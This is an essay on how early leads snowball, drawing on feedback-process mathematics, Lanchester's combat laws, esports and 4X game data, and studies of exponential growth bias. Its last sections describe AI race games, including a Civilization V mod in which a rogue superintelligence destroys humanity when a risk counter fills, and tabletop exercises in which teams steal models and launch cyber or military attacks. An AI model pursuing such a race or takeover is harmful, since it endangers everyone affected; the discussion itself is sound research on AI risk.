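*A Scaling Result for Explosive Processes*, by Mitzenmacher, Oliveira and Spencer, gives the chance that the early leader in a closer contest ends up with the monopoly. With p at 2, that chance is 60 percent from a start of 101 balls against 99, and 89 percent from 105 against 95. The paper's formula gives about 88 percent for 110 against 100, but only about 65 percent for 11 against 10, because a single ball matters more in the smaller contest even though the relative lead is the same. An extra city among ten or so is an unreliable lead for the same reason. In Pólya's urn, a start of 110 to 100 leaves the leader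 with the larger share only about three quarters of the time, so stronger feedback gives the early leader some protection against later bad luck.

When p is above 1, one bin eventually gains a complete monopoly and receives every new ball from then on. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, explains this by giving each bin its own random clock. A bin with j balls waits an average of 1/j^p for the next one. If p is 2, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. The bin would receive infinitely many balls in a finite time, just as a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity. Whichever bin reaches infinity first has the monopoly, and the other keeps the balls it had at that moment. If p is 1, the waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit, so both bins keep receiving balls. The same test works for other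 feedback rules. According to *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024), monopoly is certain if the sum is finite and has probability zero otherwise.

Even when a monopoly is inevitable, it can take a long time to emerge. Oliveira shows that the chance of having no clear leader after n balls falls roughly as n^(1−p). Ten times as many balls cut that chance to a tenth when p is 2, but only to about four-fifths when p is 1.1. Drinea and colleagues calculated that with p at 1.1 and a million balls, the chance that either bin holds over 80 percent of them is still below 80 percent. A game that lasts a few hundred turns might end long before feedback that weak had decided the winner. But once a clear leader emerges, it usually stays ahead. A bin with 52 percent of a large number of balls will almost certainly never drop to 51 percent.

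The size of each prize also matters. In *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018), balls arrive in batches. If p is 1 and each ball in a batch lands independently, both bins keep a substantial share. The paper contrasts this with a model that puts each whole batch into one bin, much as capturing a capital city gives one player a large prize all at once. In that model, one bin can come to dominate even though the feedback is only proportional.

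### How fighting uses up a lead

A player with 1,261 citizens has not beaten a neighbour with 1,147. To win by conquest, the player has to turn the larger economy into a larger army and destroy the other one. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of how numbers decide a battle. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, writes it as two equations:

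dR/dt = −g·G and dG/dt = −r·R

R and G are the numbers of red and green units still fighting, and r and g are the rates at which one red or one green unit destroys enemy units. Each side therefore loses units in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it, so r·R² − g·G² stays the same throughout the battle. This is Lanchester's square law, in which a side's strength is its units' effectiveness times the square of their number.

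If 110 units fight 100 equally good ones, the difference between the squares of their sizes is 12,100 − 10,000 = 2,100. When the smaller side has no units left, the larger has the square root of 2,100, or about 46. It has lost 64 units and destroyed 100. The ratio of the larger side to the smaller starts at 1.10, is 1.36 when the smaller side is down to 50, and is 2.5 when it is down to 20. Neither side has grown, but the relative lead widens because the smaller side loses units faster and has fewer to lose.

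A larger force can beat a more effective one. In MacKay's example, one side has twice as many units and the other has units that are three times as effective. The larger side wins because the law squares numbers but not effectiveness, which gives it an advantage of four to three. Under the same law, dividing an army weakens it. If the 110 units arrive as two groups of 55, one after the other, the 100 defeat both groups and have about 63 left.

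These results rest on strong assumptions. Every unit can fire at any enemy from the start, and switches targets as soon as it destroys one. Units on the same side are identical. No unit retreats, hides, receives reinforcements or runs out of ammunition. If units fight hand to hand, or fire blindly into an area, a side's strength is proportional to its numbers instead of their square, so 110 units still beat 100 equal ones but have only ten left. A strategy game with narrow passes, where only a few units at a time can reach the enemy, may be closer to this linear law.

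The evidence from real battles is mixed. The classic success is J. H. Engel's 1954 test of the square law against daily figures for American troops on Iwo Jima. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a 2022 reanalysis in which the square law accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the data. But the linear law accounted for 90 percent and a logarithmic version for 94, so the battle is weak evidence for any one of them over the others. At Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, none of the basic laws fitted the daily casualties well. The two sides' effectiveness seems to have changed during the fighting, perhaps with the terrain and tactics.

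MacKay expects a poor fit. A battle that meets Lanchester's conditions is a constant slaughter in which hardly anyone could keep good records, so the well-recorded battles tend to be a series of smaller engagements. Other researchers have fitted the exponents to data and found very different values for different battles. Hartley's analysis of a range of battles implies that strength grows with numbers to the power of about 0.7. Under that rule, 110 units would beat 100 and have about two left. The square law is therefore a good explanation of why concentrating an army can help, but a poor basis for predicting how much a 10 percent lead matters in a war.

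### Several processes in one game

A 4X game combines most of these processes, and the exponent differs between parts of the game. A single city in Civilization VI has an exponent close to 0. A larger city needs more food to add a citizen, but it also has more citizens gathering food. Adding the fifth citizen and adding the twelfth both take about 11 units of food per existing citizen. If every citizen brings in the same surplus, the city adds citizens at a steady pace however large it gets.

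An empire that can keep founding new cities avoids that rising price and can grow roughly in proportion to its size. Even then, its relative lead over an equally well-run neighbour widens only if it grows at a higher percentage rate, perhaps because it has better land.

Links between loops can push the exponent above 1. *Synthetic Biology for Terraformation* describes two species that help each other multiply. While both are rare, the growth of each is proportional to the product of the two populations, which is the square of either one if they are equal. Growth slows as they fill their habitat. Citizens and science can help each other in a similar way, since more citizens discover technologies sooner and better technology makes each citizen more productive. Technologies require more and more research, which lowers the exponent, and eventually the land runs out. Nobody can read a single exponent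 off the rules, and it probably changes several times during a game.

War can widen a relative lead that equal growth rates would leave unchanged. Suppose three empires grow by 5 percent per turn for 50 turns, one from 110 citizens and the others from 100. The largest then attacks one of its neighbours, with armies in proportion to population. Under the square law, it wins with about 42 percent of its army left, the same share as if it had attacked on the first turn, because the population ratio is still 1.10. If it takes all the loser's cities, with three quarters of their citizens, it has about 2,120 citizens against the remaining neighbour's 1,147, a ratio of 1.85.

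The winner may well remember all this as one long snowball, because the gap in citizens grew every turn, from 10 to 115, and then a rival collapsed. The game shows the results of growth, better land, lucky early finds and conquest in the same few totals, and each of these advantages makes the next easier to get. A player who looks only at the gap cannot tell which of them widened it, because the gap grows whether the exponent is 0.5 or 2.

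The ratio of the leader's total to the rival's is more informative, provided both totals are recorded every turn. If both sides grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio stays constant. If one side has a higher exponential rate, the ratio changes by the same percentage each turn. If growth increases more than proportionally with size, the ratio rises at an accelerating rate as both sides grow. Conquest makes the ratio jump suddenly.

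## What match records and rule changes show

Online games record both sides' totals throughout every match, so they are a good place to look for widening leads. The richest records come from esports, especially League of Legends and Dota 2. In both games, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, who earns gold and experience by killing opponents and destroying towers. Gold buys equipment, and experience makes the character stronger, so the next kill is easier.

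### How often early leads win

*Comeback Analysis in Professional League of Legends*, a personal data project, groups professional matches by the gold gap at 15 minutes. Teams ahead by up to 1,500 gold won about 62 percent of the time. Teams ahead by 1,500 to 3,000 won about 78 percent, and teams ahead by more than that won about 90 percent, so their opponents still came back in about one match in ten. The figures leave out matches that ended before the fifteenth minute, some of which were routs, so they may slightly understate how often a big early lead wins.

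Some studies report much higher accuracy in predicting winners. *Deep learning techniques for identifying KPIs in League of Legends* reports 97 percent for a dataset of 154,000 matches. Matches get easier to predict as they near their end, so this figure doesn't measure how likely an early lead is to hold.

In StarCraft, a small advantage in resources is a weak predictor of who will win a battle. *A Dataset for StarCraft AI & an Example of Armies Clustering* (2012) tries to predict the winners of battles from the value of each army and from its mix of units. When one army was worth at most 1.1 times as much as the other, picking the more valuable army was right 61.7 percent of the time. Predicting from the mix of units alone did slightly better, at 63.2 percent. Lanchester's equations predict that 110 units will always beat 100 equally good ones, but the units in opposing armies are rarely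 equally good.

The same paper says that a well-controlled army 1.5 times as strong as its opponent can keep much more than the third of its units that Lanchester's linear law predicts. The square law predicts about three quarters. Winning a StarCraft battle therefore seems to preserve a lead better than the linear law implies, at least for a player who controls the units well.

### Lead or skill?

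None of these win rates proves that leads snowball, because the team in front is usually the better one. Suppose a match has two halves, the better team wins each half three quarters of the time, and only the second half counts. The team that wins the first half then wins 62.5 percent of matches, even though its lead has no effect on the result. Such a difference in skill would be enough to explain the 62 percent win rate for small gold leads in League of Legends.

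The same explanation would account for 90 percent only if the better team won each half about 95 percent of the time. Most matches are probably not that lopsided. League of Legends tries to match teams of similar skill, and *Using Machine Learning to Predict Game Outcomes Based on Player-Champion Experience* (2021) reports that most attempts to predict the winner before the match starts are right only 55 to 60 percent of the time. But professional teams do not get evenly matched opponents, and the most lopsided matches are the most likely to produce large leads. Skill must account for part of the 90 percent, but the win rates alone don't show how much.

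Professional teams also differ in what they do with a lead. Inven Global's *Lolmetrics* reports that FlyQuest, in the North American league, won 32 percent of the matches in which it gave up an early gold lead. Immortals, then in first place, often took an early lead and was good at using it to take over the match. If strong teams gain leads more often and use them better, simply comparing teams that lead with teams that trail will overstate how much gold helps.

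One way to separate the effect of a lead from the skill of the players is to check how much the players' records still matter once a match is under way. *Real-time eSports Match Result Prediction* (2017) does this for Dota 2. Its model starts with who is playing and which characters they have chosen, then adds the gaps in gold, experience and deaths for each minute of the match. The pre-match information becomes less useful the longer the match lasts, and the minute-by-minute gaps make up for it. Predictions improve again if the model can weigh the same gap differently at different times. These results fit the idea that leads have an effect of their own, but they would also fit if leads had no effect and only reflected who was playing well that day.

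*How Gold to Make the Golden Snitch* (2024) comes closer to separating the effects of wealth and skill. It uses records from both games to estimate the chance of winning a team fight, a battle involving most of the players, from each team's wealth and the ratio of their skill ratings. This makes it possible to compare a rich but mediocre team with a poor but good one. But a rating only summarizes past results, so if a team plays unusually well one evening, some of its success will be wrongly attributed to gold.

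The paper also finds that team fights become more frequent as a match goes on, up to a limit, and that later fights are more likely to end the match. A team that has been behind for most of the match may therefore need to win only one late fight, which helps explain why teams with large leads sometimes lose.

A proper experiment would give extra gold to randomly chosen teams and measure how much more often they won. Ordinary match records cannot replace that experiment because players earn their leads, so a team that is ahead may win because of its skill rather than its extra gold.

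### Comeback gold

Developers change the rules for everyone overnight, so researchers can compare matches before and after a change. *Heterogeneous Effects of Software Patches in a Multiplayer Online Battle Arena Game* (2021) does this for a League of Legends patch, assuming that much the same players play just before and just after it. The paper studies changes to individual characters, but its warnings also apply to changes in comeback rules. Developers choose what to change because something is wrong with it, and a patch can affect good players differently from bad ones.

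Dota 2's developer, Valve, drastically changed the game's comeback rules in 2014 with patch 6.82, which gave the losing team extra gold for kills, based on how much richer the other team was. PC Invasion's *Dota 2 patches continue to lower the “comeback” gold* reports that players disagreed so strongly about the change that Valve reduced the bonus twice in two days. Valve also cut an older reward for killing an opponent who has had several kills in a row. This reward ranged from 125 to 1,000 gold before 6.82 and from 60 to 480 after the second reduction.

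In Red Bull's *Patching things up after Dota 2’s massive changes*, the player known as Purge said the changes meant his team could no longer break into the enemy base without properly winning a team fight, however large its gold lead. He thought this made people play better but casual matches less fun.

The bonus was supposed to help the losing team, but it may also have made leaders more cautious and given them a reason to prolong the match. In the forum thread *Dota 2 the winners advantage*, a player explains that if a leading team attacks the enemy base and both sides lose all five characters, the defenders get far more gold. The player says leaders therefore stay away and keep collecting gold rather than risk trying to finish the match.

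Valve later simplified the bonus so that it depended only on the wealth of the character who died and no longer on the gap between the teams, according to patch notes on SteamDB. The killers shared 70 gold plus 2.6 percent of that wealth. Five players who killed a character worth 20,000 gold would get 118 each, but only 40 each for one worth 5,000. Under the previous rule, one rich player had increased the bonus for killing any of their teammates, including the poorest.

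In 2020, patch 7.25 removed this kind of bonus, according to PC Invasion's *Dota 2 patch 7.25 reworks picks & bans, discards rubber-banding gold*. Patch 7.26 then halved the gold for kills and assists. AFK Gaming's *Ceb is not happy with the current Dota 2 patch* reports that comebacks became extremely hard, teams fought less, and the opening minutes mattered more. By this account, snowballing grew stronger, even though the leading team usually gets more of the kills. A team that is behind on gold needs a quick way to earn it, and winning fights had been that way. Sébastien "Ceb" Debs, who had twice won the game's world championship, wanted Valve to raise the rewards again.

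All this is testimony from players and reporters. A count of comebacks before and after each patch would be much better evidence, but it would still be hard to interpret because Valve changed many other things in the same patches.

Riot Games, the developer of League of Legends, added objective bounties, which give a losing team extra gold for destroying towers and killing certain monsters. In *Quick Gameplay Thoughts 2/25* (2022), the designer Riot Phroxzon explained that comeback rules should make it possible but difficult for losing teams to recover. If the rules are too strong, early leads don't matter, and if they are too weak, comebacks never happen.

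A player then complained about a match in which one team was 6,471 gold ahead after 21 minutes and 2,534 behind two minutes later. Replying as phroxz0n, the designer broke down a total swing of about 9,400 gold: 1,650 came from objective bounties, 1,400 from bounties on successful characters, and 6,350 from ordinary rewards for kills, towers, monsters and farming. The leading team had risked a fight over a powerful monster, lost the monster and four players, and then lost three towers. Without either kind of bounty, the two teams would have ended up roughly level. The comeback rules therefore accounted for the deficit, but the leading team would have lost most of its lead without them.

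### Testimony from 4X designers

4X games have no match records comparable to those from esports. Most people play them alone against computer opponents, and the matches are long. Many players quit before the end, so a collection of finished games would leave out many in which the player thought the result was obvious.

Designers' accounts of these games are testimony based on their own play, tests and complaints. Discussing Civilization VI, Beach told PCGamesN that designers want to reward smart decisions, but that those decisions usually make players strong enough to defeat almost any computer opponent. He hoped separate victory conditions would help, since most civilizations can switch to a second kind of victory if a rival blocks the first.

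William Dyce, who called the "economic snowball" endemic to the genre, planned to slow the growth of every empire's economy in Humankind and to have computer players recognize when one empire was too far ahead and gang up on it. By then, a PCGamesN reviewer had tried four preview versions and had snowballed in each. In the last one, the reviewer won a tense series of medieval wars and took over two rivals, and the lead kept growing from there. Even empires the reviewer had never met failed to keep up, and no other empire had learned to cross the ocean by the time the reviewer had claimed a whole second continent. Raising the difficulty to one level above the default made little difference.

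A weak opponent could also explain this apparent snowballing. Stephen Muray, a designer of the space strategy game Stellaris, told PCGamesN that computer players often cannot keep up with a skilled human's growth. A lasting difference in growth rates would widen the lead even without snowballing. The distant empires in Humankind had lost no land to the reviewer and may simply have played badly.

Designers have also tried to stop leaders late in the game. In Total War: Shogun 2, once the player has made enough progress, every other faction turns hostile, except perhaps loyal allies. In other Total War games, the player faces a huge invasion. Players regularly post on forums that they were already so powerful by then that they crushed these threats easily. These posts are a biased sample, since people like to boast, but they suggest that even a large coalition can come too late.

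### Civilization VII's ages

Firaxis went further in Civilization VII (2025), which deliberately interrupts the snowball. The original version divides a campaign into three ages: Antiquity, Exploration and Modern. An age ends for all players at the same time. They keep their leaders and settlements but choose new civilizations and begin a new technology tree. Most cities become towns, and players must pay to turn them back. Achievements in one age bring some bonuses in the next. Beach had presented the ages as an answer to the insurmountable leads, abandoned campaigns and tedious management he described in his development diary.

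Under these rules, a player who ends Antiquity ten technologies ahead, with twelve settlements to a neighbour's seven, loses the entire technology lead but keeps all twelve settlements, and can use them to research the new technologies faster. The reset should therefore shrink the player's overall lead at first without removing its main source.

The change divided the game's players, according to GameZone's *Civ 7 Nachtest mit neuer Wertung* (2026). In early 2025, TechPowerUp counted 38,201 people playing Civilization VII and 35,854 still playing Civilization VI, which was more than eight years old. That is a poor result for a new game in a popular series, but it doesn't measure snowballing, because players could dislike having to change civilizations even if the resets kept matches close. To find out whether the ages limit snowballing, somebody would have to count how often the player leading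 at the end of Antiquity went on to win.

In May 2026, Firaxis released Test of Time, a large free update that Multiplayer.it's *Civilization VII Test of Time* describes as an attempt to win back disappointed players. It lets players keep one civilization throughout the campaign, which removes one of the most unpopular parts of the transition between ages. This need not affect how long a lead lasts, since land and technology matter more than an empire's name. Firaxis is keeping the ages, and Wagner (2026) reports in *Firaxis Lays Out Earthrise Addon and Plans for Civilization VII's Future* that it will add a fourth as a free update in 2027.

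### When computers play each other

Computer players don't quit, and researchers can run hundreds of matches between them. For *CivBench* (2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues collected 551 eight-player games of Civilization V, using a modified version with improved computer opponents. In 307 of them, language models chose the strategy for some of the players, while the game's own AI moved the units. The researchers then trained statistical models to estimate, on every turn, each player's chance of winning from measures such as population, technology, military strength and score.

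In 146 of the games, or 26.5 percent, the winner was not the player who had looked strongest over the game as a whole. Sometimes a player won by science when others seemed to be ahead. Players who were strongest early on may well have lost more often than this, because the measure of overall strength gives more weight to later turns, when the estimates are more accurate.

The estimates become steadily more accurate as the game progresses. This could be because the outcome is still open in the early turns, which would count against the fifth claim, that the outcome is settled before it is visible. It could also be because something the models do not measure has already settled the outcome, which would support the claim. Running the same game many times from a saved position would help show which explanation is right.

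Chen and colleagues also included a player that kept its strategic settings at a baseline and picked technologies and policies at random. They assigned civilizations at random too, and adjusted for differences between civilizations. This player was rated 1,339, against 1,500 for the normal computer player. On the usual Elo scale, that means it would do better than a normal opponent a little over a quarter of the time, so good strategic choices clearly matter but do not guarantee a win.

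Starting positions can matter even more. *AI Survivor Season One Alternate Histories* describes repeated games of Civilization IV between the same six computer-controlled leaders, who started in the same places each time. Three of them nearly always ended up behind the other three. Two had hopeless starting positions, and the third had a slightly weak one and a personality that could not make up for it. The best these three could usually hope for was to join an attack on somebody else, but a stronger leader almost always joined in too, took some of the land and stayed ahead of them. So a coalition can bring down one leader and strengthen another. Fully separating the effects of good land and good play would take more games with the starting positions swapped.

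### Ahead on the wrong measure

Chen and colleagues found that a player's score in Civilization was, on its own, a good guide to who was leading only in games that ended in conquest. An earlier fan project, reported in the forum thread *650 AI Game 4UC Stats / Analysis*, had found signs of this in 650 games of Civilization V between computer players. Among the winners, those with higher final scores were much more likely to have won by conquest, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation was −0.30 for cultural victories and close to zero for scientific ones.

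These figures compare winners only with other winners. They show that cultural winners tend to have lower scores than conquerors, not that a high score makes a cultural victory less likely. When the thread's statistician included all 5,200 players, including losers, a higher score went with a better chance of every kind of victory. The correlations were weak, from 0.09 to 0.32, so score is a poor predictor of which player will win.

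In a 2026 test game of Civilization VI, a language model led in trade and alliances but lost when France won a cultural victory. That kind of victory depends on attracting tourists, where France was ahead.

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark with the same name, tested how well language models notice such threats. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, all of which now have stronger successors. In 23 full games against Civilization VI's built-in opponents, the models won three, all by science, and lost 20.

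The models played through text commands and saw only what they requested, whereas a human player notices the map, the scores and the health of the units without trying. The instructions recommended checking every player's progress towards victory every 20 turns, but the models checked only every 30 to 75 turns. They used at most about 2 percent of their commands to watch the wider game, and most of the rest to move units, manage cities and look up local details.

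In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed a rival's approaching victory at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of them, the model did not check during those last 20 turns. A player can therefore miss a rival's lead by not checking for it, even when the information is freely available.

In the other 12 defeats, the model did check but still lost. Andrews and colleagues do not claim that more frequent checks would have saved any of the games. Some models may have detected the threat and responded badly, since they also failed to carry out many of the plans they wrote for the next ten turns. Others may have detected it too late to act. According to the instructions, an empire with three cities on turn 100 would find it hard to catch up with one that had five, and these games could last more than 300 turns.

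## What players conclude in experiments and AI race exercises

A player who checks every rival's totals still has to judge how quickly a gap will grow, and whether the leader is ahead because of skill, luck or the rules. Researchers have tested both judgements with simple tasks unrelated to strategy games. Others have built games about a race to develop advanced AI, which show how people act when they think a rival is about to win.

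### Guessing how fast something grows

In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people exponentially growing numbers or graphs and asked them to continue the series by intuition. The answers were far too low. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, explain that a simple model describes these answers well. People multiply by a constant factor, but the factor is much too small. If each number in the series is e^b times the one before, people continue it as if the multiplier were α·e^(βb), with α at 1 or slightly more and β usually below 0.2.

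With α at 1 and β at 0.2, someone who has watched a number double at every step expects it to grow by only about 15 percent per step from then on. If it keeps doubling, it will be 32 times as large after five more steps, but they expect it to be only twice as large. Psychologists call this underestimation exponential growth bias.

The bias could lead a player to read too much into a gap that has already opened and to underestimate one that is still opening. In the earlier example, two sides start with 110 and 100 citizens, both grow at 5 percent per turn, and the gap reaches 115 after 50 turns. A player with a β of 0.2 would have expected a gap of only 16, and might attribute the difference to snowballing although the relative lead has not changed. If the leader instead grows at 6 percent, the ratio rises from 1.10 to 1.77, while the same player would have expected about 1.21. This is an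 extrapolation, because participants in the experiments judged one series at a time, not two competitors.

Seeing more data does not seem to help people predict exponential growth. When Wagenaar and Timmers showed people more points from the same series, their estimates did not improve. Living through exponential growth may not help much either. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* describes an experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic, when exponential growth was constantly in the news. The 122 participants each looked at 20 graphs and still greatly underestimated what would come next. They did worst with linear scales and with epidemics already well advanced. With logarithmic scales, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, some estimates came close to the truth.

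How someone describes the growth also matters. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, one group learned an epidemic's daily growth rate and another learned how long cases took to double. The correct answers are based on 974 cases growing for 30 days.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rates | Median answer, given doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | About 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
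| Fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | Almost 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by changing from fast to slow growth | About 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

People given doubling times did better on every question, and their median answer for slow growth was even slightly too high. Errors were worst on the last question, where about nine in ten people in both groups gave biased answers. That question is also the closest to the designer's problem of restraining a leader. Someone who underestimates how fast a lead compounds will also underestimate how much modestly reducing the leader's growth rate would achieve over a hundred turns.

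Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made considerably smaller errors in judging exponential growth when the series went down instead of up, though only about a quarter of those given numbers got the answer right. Strategy games contain some falling numbers, such as the turns a city needs to train a soldier, which decrease as production rises.

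A short explanation can also help. In an online experiment reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues (2020) reminded one group that the virus spread faster each day and that American cases were doubling every three days. The reminder significantly changed the shape of the growth curve people had in mind. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, which repeats the experiment with political science students, reports that Lammers and colleagues also walked people through the arithmetic step by step. Both methods reduced the bias and increased support for social distancing.

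Civilization exposes players to plenty of compound growth but usually does not explain it. Players do find out within hours whether a forecast was right, unlike readers of a news graph. These experiments did not test strategy-game players, so it is unclear whether that feedback is enough to correct the bias.

### How winners explain winning

The second judgement, why the leader is ahead, is harder to study. In most games the better player usually wins, so a League of Legends team that credits its skill for a victory may well be right. Molina, Bucca and Macy (2019) avoided this problem by inventing a game that involved almost no skill.

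The idea for the study came from a card game that sociology students at Cornell University were playing. *Winners Overlook Rigged Games' Lack of Fairness, Study Finds* (Associated Press, 2019) reports that the game rewarded whoever had already won, and that Molina noticed the winners thought they had won by skill.

Bucca and Molina describe their version, the Swap Game, in TheScienceBreaker's *It's not just how the game is played*. Two people play seven rounds. Each round, both players get nine cards, and the first to get rid of them wins. Before the next round, the players exchange one or two cards. In one version, the loser of the last round has to give up the strongest cards and gets the winner's weakest, which is positive feedback, as in LeBlanc's first version of basketball. In another, the winner gives up the strongest cards, which is negative feedback. In the baseline, the players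 exchange random cards.

The researchers randomly assigned about 1,000 online players to different versions of the game. Everybody earned $2.50, and the overall winner of each game got another $5. Afterwards, the players said whether the outcome was fair and whether luck, skill or the rules had mattered most.

Molina told the Associated Press that 60 percent of winners thought the game was fair, compared with 30 percent of losers, and that winners credited talent three times as often, although luck and the exchange rules had decided who won. The two groups disagreed most when the exchanges were random. The gap narrowed when the rules openly favoured one side, but winners were still more likely than losers to call the outcome fair, even when the rules had helped them. As the advantage became more blatant, fewer winners called the game fair or credited skill. Molina named this the Warren Buffett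 effect, after the billionaire who has called for higher taxes on the rich.

A later experiment found something similar when it was less clear why people had won. *I win it's fair, you win it's not* (Kandul and Nikolaychuk, 2023) used a version of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide some money. The procedure for choosing that person seemed to depend on what the participants did, but was random. Participants were more willing to regard the procedure as legitimate if it had favoured them.

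These findings suggest some caution about what people learn from usually being the runaway leader. Many 4X players play alone, on a difficulty setting they can beat, so they win most of their games. If the results carry over, these players will give too much credit to their own strategy and too little to a good starting position or weak computer opponents. They may come to believe that the best planner gets the early lead, when a few lucky draws could have produced it, as in Pólya's urn. They also mostly see leads that nobody managed to stop.

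Losers have the opposite bias and more readily blame something other than skill, so a forum post complaining that a game snowballs deserves as much skepticism as one boasting of a crushing victory.

Either bias could be weaker or stronger in a 4X game. Bucca and Molina warn against generalizing from a card game worth $5, and Molina told the Associated Press that the participants were younger, whiter and richer than Americans as a whole. Players of 4X games also know about snowballing and often discuss it. But players easily notice when an opponent hands over the best cards, and they may not notice how much an extra river valley on turn 10 helps them over hundreds of turns. Bucca and Molina speculate that the gap between winners and losers might be wider where advantages are less conspicuous.

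### Superintelligence in Civilization V

In January 2018, researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) released Superintelligence, a modification ("mod") that adds advanced AI to Civilization V. Shai Shapira developed it, and Shahar Avin managed the project. Avin said the team wanted players to experience the tensions and difficult decisions on the way to superintelligent AI.

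The mod replaces the usual scientific victory, a spaceship to Alpha Centauri, with a race to collect AI research points. Rock Paper Shotgun's review, *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod*, explains the rules. Players build research centres to get points, and the first to collect enough wins the game. But every research centre on the map adds to a shared risk counter. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence destroys humanity and everybody loses. Safety centres slow the counter, but they require technologies that players reach well after starting AI research. Players can also develop military AI, which strengthens their armies and adds considerably to the risk.

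These rules create a conflict between each player's interest and the group's. A research centre gives points only to its owner but puts every player at risk. A safety centre protects everyone, though its owner alone bears the burden of building it. If two players are level, each has a reason to build research centres quickly and hope that the other will build safety centres.

The Rock Paper Shotgun reviewer did not face that choice. By the time the new technologies appeared, the reviewer was so far ahead that military AI was not tempting, and it was easier to wait for safety centres than to rush to build an unsafe number of research centres. A runaway lead reduced the danger in this game because the leader could wait. Waiting would not have worked if a rival had kept building research centres, since everyone loses when the counter reaches 800, including a careful leader. This was also only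 one game, against computer opponents. The reviewer attributed the easy lead to the difficulty setting, a more modest explanation than the Swap Game would lead us to expect from a winner.

According to PC Gamer's *University of Cambridge launches Civ 5 superintelligence mod*, the mod's creators suggested starting in the modern era because the mod only affects the last part of a campaign. A player who starts there has had less time to build a decisive lead, so the race is more likely to be close.

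Michael Cook, an AI researcher who created a game-designing program called Angelina, criticized the mod in a blog post. Rock Paper Shotgun quotes him as calling it "more like a branding activity for the lab" than an effort to inform the public, and the MetaFilter thread *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018) quotes him at greater length. In the mod, a rogue AI always takes over unless players prevent it. Cook worried that players would take this too seriously because the mod had Cambridge's name on it.

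The reviewer did not think the mod exaggerated the danger, but objected that it gave players another false certainty. They know that disaster comes at exactly 800, while real developers would not know how close they were. The reviewer conceded that few people would enjoy a long game that ended without warning.

A commenter in the MetaFilter thread defended the fixed catastrophe on practical grounds, arguing that if the disaster were as unlikely as Cook thought, a player might have to play thousands of times to see it. Designers can instead leave the outcome to chance, though they still have to choose the odds. Stellaris, for example, includes a machine uprising that does not occur in every campaign, and the same commenter had never seen one.

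Avin told MIT Technology Review (*A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat*) that the team also wanted to see how players would respond when they had to make decisions about AI. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the mod's effect on players, so there is no good evidence that it changed their beliefs about AI.

### Intelligence Rising

Avin also helped design Intelligence Rising, in which people play the governments and companies in an AI race. According to *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), the game grew directly out of work that had identified role-play as a good way to explore AI's future. It is a tabletop exercise, a format that military and government planners use to talk through a crisis while a facilitator decides what happens.

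The early versions had few rules, and the facilitator determined the technical progress and the effects of the players' actions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reports more than 30 events with between three and 70 participants. A game usually had four to eight turns, each standing for one or two years. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035, unemployment was 17.1 percent and someone had built human-level AI. Estimates from various sources of the chance that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 percent.

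Avin and colleagues then designed a more structured game for eight people. Two played the Chinese president and defence minister, and two played their American counterparts. The others played the chief executives and heads of AI research at Tencent and Alphabet. Each organization had a limited supply of "AI talent" to use on research or products, and rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project. Players could do research in public or in secret, and could try to hire talent away from one another.

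This gives the game a positive feedback loop of the kind in Dormans's diagrams, because talent produces research and successful research helps attract more talent. Avin and colleagues found that in almost every game, players put everything they could into more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and when earlier advances had proved dangerous.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of a later version, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had eight to 12 players, in two government teams and two company teams. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, such as imposing a regulation or blockading a port, and divides up its research capacity. Teams make these decisions without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then works out all the results together,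 often with dice. Each team has money and separate scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

The technology tree has four levels. The top level is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as the invention of farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it must roll dice to find out whether it is safe. Individual teams can win, but under some conditions all of them lose.

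### Leaders, runners-up and agreements

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that several teams often reached transformative AI on the same final turn, which they summarize as "winners take all rather than winner takes all". This is not much like snowballing in a 4X game, where one player pulls steadily away. The story also ended badly if any team's system was unsafe. They do not report how often the early leader won.

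The followers kept up partly by stealing AI models or research secrets, which was one of the most common events in the exercise. Many victims learned only at the end that a rival had what they had spent the whole game developing. Late in the game, one alliance surprisingly often led in research while the other led in cyber power. A team in first place on the technology tree could therefore be vulnerable, like a Civilization player with a high score but no defence against France's tourism. Followers could use their cyber power to remove the leader's research advantage.

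Cyber power also gave one side a decisive strategic advantage in a few games before anyone had built transformative AI, and those games ended there. Players could build up cyber power in secret, whereas everyone could usually see an increase in military power. These games most closely match the fifth claim, that the outcome is settled before it is visible.

In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop the front-runner from finishing. The attackers were usually a government and an allied company, such as China and Tencent, and they used cyber or military force. A few games ended in nuclear war. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the runner-up felt justified because a rival's transformative AI looked like a threat to its own existence.

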